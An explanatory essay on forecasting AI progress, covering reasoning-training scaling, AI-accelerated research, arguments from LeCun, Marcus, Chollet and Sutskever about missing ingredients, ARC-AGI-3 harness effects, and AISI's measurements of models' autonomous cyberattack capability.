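In November 2024, several news reports suggested that larger pretraining runs were no longer producing the expected gains. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of their developers' hopes. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had long argued for scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied that progress had hit a wall.

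OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and later discontinued it, even though its gains were consistent with scaling laws. Those laws predict only a small fall in loss for ten times the compute, so a model can match its predicted loss and still not be worth its price to customers.

Progress then sped up on most of the measures Epoch AI tracked, around the time developers introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that in the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning after pretraining, used more compute for inference, and had models write out their reasoning. It is therefore hard to say how much each change contributed.

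OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, two months before the reports of a slowdown, so anyone who took those reports to mean that progress was ending overlooked a method that was already public. Larger training runs may still help too. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos's jump in ability might come from an unusually large increase in training compute, though he warns that this is a single data point and that the increase may not be repeatable.

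### How reasoning training works

A common form of reasoning training repeats three steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, for example 16, and writes out its reasoning each time.
2. A program checks the answers and gives each attempt a score, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The developer subtracts the average score from each attempt's score, then adjusts the parameters to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

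If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reasoning training therefore needs problems that the model only sometimes solves, and a fixed set becomes less useful as the model improves.

OpenAI's first results for o1 came from AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o, its main model at the time, solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. When o1 used more inference compute to attempt each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it solved 83%. OpenAI's charts showed accuracy rising by roughly the same amount each time the company multiplied either reasoning training or thinking time by the same factor.

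Reasoning training used little compute at first. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero as for its pretraining. A tenfold increase from there would raise the total training compute by about a third. A second tenfold increase would multiply the total by about 3.5. OpenAI increased its reasoning-training compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and a developer can make such an increase only a few times before reasoning training takes up most of its training compute.

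### A known method or a new one

Reasoning training can be seen either as a known method given more compute or as a new method. The first interpretation is what Sutton's essay would lead one to expect, and it fits the fact that reinforcement learning is decades old and that Khatri and colleagues built their best training recipe from existing techniques. But nobody could have forecast o1's exam results by extrapolating the pretraining curve, and the people who expected pretraining alone to be enough didn't predict them, which supports the second interpretation.

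If reasoning training is an ordinary method, the exhaustion argument has to cover more inputs than human text. A shortage of text limits pretraining, but it doesn't directly limit how many attempts a model can make at problems that a computer can check. In that case, the continuation argument also gets some support, because known methods were enough for another large gain.

If reasoning training is a new method, the exhaustion argument left out something that researchers could discover. The continuation argument is weakened more, because its premise that current methods lack nothing essential would have been false, or at least unproven, in early 2024. Its defenders can always call the latest method an old one after it succeeds, unless they name the known methods in advance and say what each should achieve. Whether reasoning training is new or old, a plateau in pretraining wasn't enough to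 end progress.

### Fitted ceilings in reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia chips to study how reinforcement learning scales. They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 similar problems held back from training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the average success rate with this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

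R₀ is the starting success rate, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. One comparison gave a B of about 2 for ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe. The table shows what that value implies.

| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
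| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |

Unlike the power laws for loss, this curve soon levels off near a ceiling, after which more training adds almost nothing. The fitted ceiling for ScaleRL on a model with 8 billion parameters was a success rate of 0.61, and three repeated runs suggested an error margin of 0.02. In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. On a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

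These are extrapolations of less than threefold, so they can't rule out slow gains far beyond the data. The formula also assumes a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues chose it because it gave more stable fits than a power law, and a success rate can't rise above 1 in any case. The ceiling applies to one model and one set of training problems, and other changes can move it:

| Change to the training | Effect on the fitted ceiling |
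|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer | Rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different loss function (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Rises by a large margin |
| Longer reasoning, up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Rises, though early progress is slower |
| More problems in each training step | Rises, though early progress is slower |
| A larger model | Rises a lot |
| Less idle time between writing attempts and learning from them | About the same, but reached sooner |
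| A different way of rescaling the scores | About the same |

Before the change in arithmetic, a forecaster could have fitted an accurate curve and concluded that the method would stop improving at 0.52. That change added nine points by fixing small numerical mismatches between the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained the model on them.

The effect of each improvement also depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from ScaleRL, the ceiling hardly changed. Going back to the old loss function mostly made training less efficient, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. The improvements seem to partly substitute for one another, so a developer can't add up their separate effects.

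The larger model used a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute to beat the smaller model's final performance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, ranks model size as the most important of the four ways to scale that Khatri and colleagues tested. Reasoning training therefore doesn't fully replace pretraining. If developers stopped making better pretrained models, they might also lose one of the main ways to raise the ceiling on reasoning.

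### Poor returns and falling prices

In 2025, Toby Ord used OpenAI's charts for o1 to estimate the returns to reasoning training and longer thinking. A hundredfold increase in reasoning-training compute raised scores about as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. He treated a thousandfold increase in inference compute as roughly equivalent to a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is about the gap between one GPT generation and the next. By these estimates, matching that gap with reasoning training alone would take about a millionfold increase in its compute.

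Ord thinks developers have already made an increase of about that size, which they could afford because they started from almost nothing. Another such increase would be far beyond any budget. He concludes that much of the future gain would have to come from longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every use, unlike training, which is a one-time cost.

This is a good argument against extrapolating the gains of 2024 and 2025. The exact figures are less reliable because they come from one company's early charts for one exam. Khatri and colleagues found that the returns depend heavily on the training recipe, and that a better one can get more from the same compute.

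The main reply to the worry about inference costs is Epoch AI's data on falling prices. In 2025 Epoch found that the price of reaching a fixed score had been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. An answer that costs 100 times too much today would be affordable in about 14 months at the median rate, and in a little over two years at the slowest. More recently, The Decoder reported that Anthropic claimed Claude Opus 5 performs about as well as its predecessor with 26% fewer compute steps on average.

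Ord's estimate could still be right even though answers have become cheaper, because the price of the best new results can rise while the price of older abilities falls. Some of the price cuts may also come from competition. But they do show that an ability first reached by expensive thinking can spread soon afterwards. An attacker who can't afford a new capability in January may be able to afford it the next spring.

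### Many agents in parallel

A developer can also run many copies of a model at once instead of letting one think for longer. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents, running for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In an essay the following month, Naam objected that we can't tell from the number of agents how much the extra ones contributed. OpenAI would have to repeat the attempt with 100 agents, or 1,000, to find out.

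Naam argues that extra agents mostly add speed. On harder problems, he finds the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop. The clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. If going from 10 agents to 100 adds five points to a score, going from 100 to 1,000 adds another five.

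Some forecasts of AI-run research assume much more. Naam cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and co-authors in which doubling the research workforce makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. At that rate, 100 times as many researchers would speed up improvement about 570-fold. If output instead grew as the workforce to the power of 0.2, one of the rates on Naam's scale of diminishing returns, the same increase in researchers would speed up improvement only 2.5-fold.

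Naam admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. His evidence also concerns how well teams solve hard problems, while AI research includes many separate experiments that agents can run in parallel. He acknowledges this, but expects runaway progress to also require new concepts, which parallel agents seem less useful for finding. Epoch AI similarly writes that forecasting automated research requires knowing how quickly technology improves our ability to use more research effort at once. It still thinks automation will probably lead to a technological explosion, but considers the usual evidence about its timing incomplete.

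### What the laboratories report about AI-run research

If AI systems can do AI research, they might improve algorithms when other inputs run short. Most of the evidence comes from AI developers. Anthropic published its figures in *When AI builds itself*, and *RSI Is the New AGI* summarises them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces OpenAI's chart of spending on coding agents, and Naam uses OpenAI's data on experiments. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports how much more productive Anthropic's staff think they are.

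| Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | From under 5% to 80% |
| Code output per person at Anthropic | 8 times |
| Daily spending on coding agents by OpenAI's median researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August |
| Tokens used per researcher at OpenAI | 124 times |
| Experiments run per researcher at OpenAI | 1.6 times |
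| Productivity of Anthropic staff with the best internal model, by their own estimate | About 12 times |

The measures of activity are much higher than the measure closest to research output. The parts of a project that AI speeds up least can explain much of this gap. If AI makes half of the work on a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. The staff estimates may also be too high. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called them very weak evidence because they came from quick polls and because a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual workers. In a survey by METR (2026), people reported that AI tools had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

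Code output may be a reasonable guide to productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, merging eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone more than double individual researchers' productivity.

The best available check on these reports is METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic. METR used the company's own index of benchmark scores to estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Zvi quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

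METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is. Outsiders also can't check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this criticism in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and said that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. However, METR also found that Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

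### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up research for a while without the acceleration sustaining itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the difference with elasticities, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% rise in AI capability makes research 0.5% more productive, and a 1% rise in research productivity raises capability by 0.4%. The product of these elasticities is 0.2, so a 1% gain in capability from any source leads to a further 0.2%, then 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1.25%. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last and the acceleration would sustain itself.

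Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough for this, though it seems to be strengthening. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, which would put the current product in the simplified example at 0.1 to 0.2. He builds on Cunningham and colleagues' model, so his estimate isn't independent support. Two of the model's authors, writing for METR (2026), describe its numbers as very loose and meant as a first draft. They list several things that could stop an acceleration, including shortages of data and of compute for experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

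Naam gives other reasons for doubt. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had led people to expect, and each further improvement takes more resources than the last. He also wrote in September that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's later results, which include unreleased models, count against that claim, at least for Anthropic. They don't refute his other two reasons, because the pace can double with feedback well below the threshold.

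*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes fast progress from self-sustaining progress. Its model compares the strength of the feedback from AI self-improvement with how quickly further progress gets harder. Progress can be fast while the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, and the feedback can become strong enough before anyone sees progress accelerate. Benchmark scores alone therefore can't show whether the feedback is self-sustaining.

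The economist Noah Smith summarises both sides in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that a computer can check results in AI research, as it can in mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years. His comparison fits work like making code run faster better than it fits ideas whose value appears only in a very large training run, which takes months and can't be repeated thousands of times for practice.

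The time each round of improvement takes also limits how explosive the feedback can be. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that capability can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. If each AI generation doubles capability and takes half as long to build as the one before, starting at six months, infinitely many generations fit into a year. If no generation can take less than a month, capability ends up doubling every month, which is extremely fast but doesn't reach infinity at any date.

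A forecast of a plateau depends mainly on whether the feedback is above or below the threshold. If it is below, AI-run research only magnifies gains that start elsewhere, so its contribution would shrink if growth in compute and human research effort slowed. Progress could keep accelerating through better algorithms if the feedback is above the threshold, even with a fixed stock of chips, until it reached some other limit.

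### Predicting the next method

Pretraining and reasoning training may each level off while overall progress continues. Ge and colleagues model this by multiplying several S-shaped curves. Forecasters can often predict how one curve will continue in the near term, but to predict when overall progress will end, they also need to know how often new methods will arrive and how much each will add.

If every current method levelled off, and new ones of similar importance arrived at random but at a steady average rate, the chance that none arrived within t years would be e^(−t/w), where w is the average wait in years.

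| Average wait for a new method | Chance of none within two years |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 14% |
| 3 years | 51% |
| 10 years | 82% |

The past record is too short to show precisely how often new methods arrive. Two have arrived in the seven years since 2019, if we count reasoning training and the training on human feedback that turned language models into chatbots. That is an average wait of three and a half years, but with only two events, the 95% interval for the average runs from about one year to 29 years. The chance of going two years without a new method could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 93%. Counting reasoning training as an old method would change these estimates.

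AI-run research could also change how quickly new methods arrive. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If that remains true, AI may mostly raise the ceilings of existing methods, as the change in arithmetic did for Khatri and colleagues, and the wait for new methods will still depend on people. If AI systems start to invent methods as important as reasoning training, the wait will be shorter than the past record suggests.

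## Arguments that current methods lack something essential

Researchers who think AI needs a new method usually name something that they say today's language models can't learn, however much compute developers use, but they disagree about what it is. Most of them expect gains to end short of human-level ability, though not necessarily soon.

### LeCun on compounding errors

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture, that autoregressive models lack something essential. These models, which include nearly all language models, write one token at a time and build on what they have already written.

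1. Each new token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
2. An answer that has left this set never gets back.
3. An answer of n tokens is therefore correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

LeCun concluded that auto-regressive LLMs are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them. He repeated the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

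Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if each token has a 1% chance of an error, and about every 700 if that chance is 0.1%. Models now succeed at tasks that take far more tokens. If an agent writes a million tokens on a software task and succeeds half the time, LeCun's formula implies an error rate of about 0.00007% per token. Either fatal errors are extremely rare, or the model recovers from many of its mistakes.

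Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions, especially that errors are permanent. A program that checks proofs, for example, can reject a bad step and let the model try again. Suppose a model goes wrong on 1% of steps, then has a 10% chance of recovering at each later step. After 1,000 steps, it has about a 91% chance of being on track, compared with 0.004% under LeCun's formula. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* adds that a model can notice and correct a wrong answer in its own written reasoning. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that the most common of several answers is often more accurate than a single one, which is hard to explain if errors only accumulate in every attempt. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a new limit for long outputs, but it too assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier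 error.

LeCun's argument is strongest for errors that go unnoticed or can't be reversed. An agent that sends a contract to the wrong client can't unsend it, and no program can check every claim in a history essay. LeCun also said that language models can't be made factual, and they still have trouble with facts. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best model scores only 54 on a factual recall test scored from −100 to +100. His claim would be refuted if models' factual answers stayed correct as they got longer, without outside checks.

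### What a small gain in step accuracy is worth

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to reach a more optimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a model gets each step right with probability p, setting p^H equal to a required success rate s gives H, the number of steps it can manage:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
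|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | Less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to a score on short questions, but it lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Scores on short tests can therefore appear to level off while time horizons keep growing exponentially. The formula doesn't show, however, that step accuracy will keep improving. If it stopped at 0.999, the model could complete tasks of at most about 693 steps with 50% success, and tasks only about one-seventieth as long with 99% success.

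Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models went many more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could also do each step.

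The researchers then gave leading models many words at once, let them reason, and measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5 gets about 99.99% of steps right and Gemini about 99.8%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step produces an 18-fold difference in list length. An ordinary program could do these sums perfectly. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

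### Errors that lead to more errors

The models' accuracy also fell from turn to turn, whereas LeCun's argument assumes a constant error rate e. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. Accuracy on turn 100 fell somewhat even when every earlier answer was correct, so a long input lowers accuracy by itself. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

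*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes how earlier errors can make later ones more likely. In its formula, the error rate at step t is q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the initial error rate and c is the influence of earlier errors. If q is 0.1% and c is 1%, the error rate reaches about 5% by step 400. The paper presents the formula only as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data.

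Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely, matters most in tasks where mistakes can be corrected, because it makes recovery less likely. When a single error ruins the task, later errors don't change the outcome.

Making the models larger did not solve this problem, but a different training method did. Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed almost perfectly over 100 turns of correct history, but they still did worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning training and their reasoning switched on did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be because the training rewards success rather than likely text, or because the models no longer saw their old reasoning and so were less influenced by earlier turns.

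### LeCun on world models

LeCun objects more broadly that text contains little of what people know about the physical world, so a model trained on text can't predict well what an action will do, and can't plan. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much data as a language model of the time got from 10 trillion tokens. He adds that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours.

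Even if children learn quickly because they have already seen so much, LeCun thinks training models on more video wouldn't be enough, because a model that has to predict every pixel wastes effort on details that nobody could predict. His alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot using one version of JEPA moved objects it had never seen before. In September 2026 LeCun still held that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

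A robot that ran on an ordinary language model and could clear the table in any home would refute him, but robots are far from that. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, April 2026) reported that they succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, such as folding clothes or washing dishes. They do much better on factory production lines, which are much more predictable than an unfamiliar kitchen. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with 96% success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

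LeCun's claim that language models can't plan has held up less well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played puzzle games it had never seen. Astra worked out how the objects interacted, wrote the rules down in its own shorthand, and used them to plan its moves. These rules are a world model in LeCun's sense, though of a small world where the same move always has the same effect.

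### Marcus on generalisation

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well only near their training examples. In an early experiment, he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he tested it on odd numbers, it failed to copy the final 1, though a person would have worked out the rule. Marcus expects more data to widen the range of examples a network covers without teaching it to follow rules outside that range. He therefore wants to combine networks with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules.

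A model that reliably solved problems unlike anything in its training data would refute the argument that current methods can't generalize beyond that data. Outsiders can rarely check whether a problem is new to a model, because companies don't publish their training data, and defenders of the argument can always say that the data contained something similar.

Unpublished mathematics problems are among the better tests, and LeCun's slides also list mathematics as a weakness of language models. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI later corrected the set, cutting it from 50 problems to 43, so scores before and after aren't strictly comparable, but the change is too small to explain the later gains. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem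 that no AI had yet solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Models can evidently combine what they know to solve new and very hard problems. It is harder to say whether they do this by following rules in Marcus's sense.

Marcus's remedy has some support. Case and Danger built a purely symbolic program that solved 13% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with coloured grids. Combined with the neural network that had won the previous year's competition, it scored 31.5% on the competition's tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives that year's best score as 24%. Language models can also write symbolic programs themselves. Astra wrote a maze solver and search algorithms when ARC Prize let it run code during its games. Marcus could fairly call that a hybrid, although a language model built the symbolic part.

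Models also still fail at tasks that seem to need only a simple rule. Anyone who knows how the hands of an analogue clock work can read a clock they have never seen, but Lynch lists telling the time among models' weaknesses, along with learning from video and planning in several steps. Her report appeared before Astra, so its remark about planning may be out of date.

### Chollet on novel problems

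François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, called language models a dead end for artificial general intelligence in a podcast interview quoted in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that definition, a high score on a familiar kind of test is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can raise the score by adding training examples. ARC Prize therefore builds puzzles that ordinary people can solve without training and that models can't have practised. If a model solved them with no more experience than a person needs, the strong form of his argument would be wrong.

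Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that models had effectively saturated ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 by the time ARC-AGI-3 came out.

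| Date | Test | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry, on a small budget | 24% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | All leading models | Below 1% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

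A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model remembers. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The other harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features keep the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

Before the launch, ARC Prize had guessed that models would need many more moves than people to work out each game. With the provider's harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't learn new tasks efficiently. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

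### Sutskever and learning on the job

Ilya Sutskever's argument is less specific. He divides the recent history of AI into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Transformer quotes him as saying that it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". On this view, developers have already scaled the known recipe so far that scaling it further won't be enough. Sutskever expects progress to come from new ideas and doesn't say that it will end. It would count against his argument if a developer got another jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by changing only the scale of a published recipe.

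Transformer's article also describes a more concrete gap. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it doesn't learn from its work as a new employee does. It also needs far more experience than a person. The article's writer qualified for a driving test after 50 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have driven over 100,000 times as far. The difference is enormous even allowing for two ways the comparison is unfair to Waymo. The company's total includes miles driven long after its cars could drive well, and the writer had spent years watching the world before she first drove.

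Vakde's small experiment in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* shows how far current methods get with little data. A small transformer trained from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the ARC tests, but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Two people who tried a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Notes can partly replace learning on the job, because a model can read what it wrote earlier. Astra learned each new game this way, without any change to its parameters. But a game is short, and some skills are hard to write down, such as a lawyer's feel for which clauses a certain judge will dislike. A test that lasts an afternoon can't show whether notes are enough. The argument from continual learning would fail if a model with fixed parameters worked in one job for a year and improved as much as a good new hire.

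### What got models past the barriers

Supporters of scaling can read the ARC-AGI-3 scores as a success for bigger and better-trained models. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the best score rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months. The developers have not said how much of the increase came from more compute and how much from new training techniques.

The software around the models, called the harness, also made a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the provider's harness and reasoning effort set to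 none, 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to almost 100%, though this is a vendor's report about its own product.

With much the same settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38% and Astra almost 100%, so better software wasn't enough without a better model. As with compute and algorithms, the contributions of the software and the model can't be cleanly separated.

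Some missing-ingredient arguments claim that pretraining alone would never be enough for these tests, which may well be true, since every model that did well also had reasoning training. Others make the stronger claim that no system built around a language model could pass them, which is false. A low score can also reflect the software used to run the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% partly because it lacked access to its own earlier reasoning, which its developer could restore by changing two settings, so the score was weaker evidence of a missing ability to learn than it first appeared.

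### Why a failed barrier doesn't rule out others

Each of these arguments rests on the claims that models lack some ingredient and that a certain task requires it. If a model then does the task, either the model has the ingredient or the task never required it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, mostly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Its win showed that playing chess at the highest level doesn't require general intelligence, contrary to what many people had thought. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 leave both possibilities open, and ARC Prize is already looking for tests of open-ended innovation.

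The record of past barriers is also misleading, because the ones that current methods can overcome fall first. Suppose human-level AI requires ten abilities, and current methods can learn only nine of them. Developers would achieve the nine in turn, and sceptics who had called each one a barrier would be wrong nine times. Until developers reached the tenth, the record would look the same as if current methods could learn all ten. Nine failed predictions are a good reason to doubt the next person who names a barrier, especially if they repeat an earlier argument, but they can't show that current methods can learn the tenth ability.

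Persistent failures can also have more than one explanation. Robots may do badly in kitchens because the method can't learn physical skills, or because developers have much less data on washing dishes than on writing software. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train robots on far more household data and see whether the success rate rises. If it stayed near 12% after a hundredfold increase in data, LeCun's case would be much stronger.

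## Forecasts of safety-relevant capabilities

Even if someone found a limit on what current methods can learn, that limit might not show whether models will be able to break into a company's network or help a novice make a virus, so forecasters have to measure those abilities directly. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since 2023.

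### Cyberattack

AISI gives models self-contained hacking tasks, such as exploiting a weakness in a web application, and calculates their time horizons much as METR does for software tasks, but at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

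In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. In two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 8 hours at the first rate and about 34 hours at the second. Some of the difference may come from the starting dates, because AISI's earlier chart went back to 2023 and the later estimate begins with the first reasoning models. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

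Both rates turned out to be too slow. In the about six months between the releases of Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, a horizon of 16 minutes would have grown to 27 minutes at the first rate and 39 minutes at the second. Instead, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and also solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI can't tell how far these models' horizons extend because its longest task takes 12 hours. It also doesn't know whether these results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

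Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating, and that some of them point to GPT-5.5, which matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it also makes the jump in cyber capability harder to dismiss as a fluke, because two companies had reached a similar level by May 2026.

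AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

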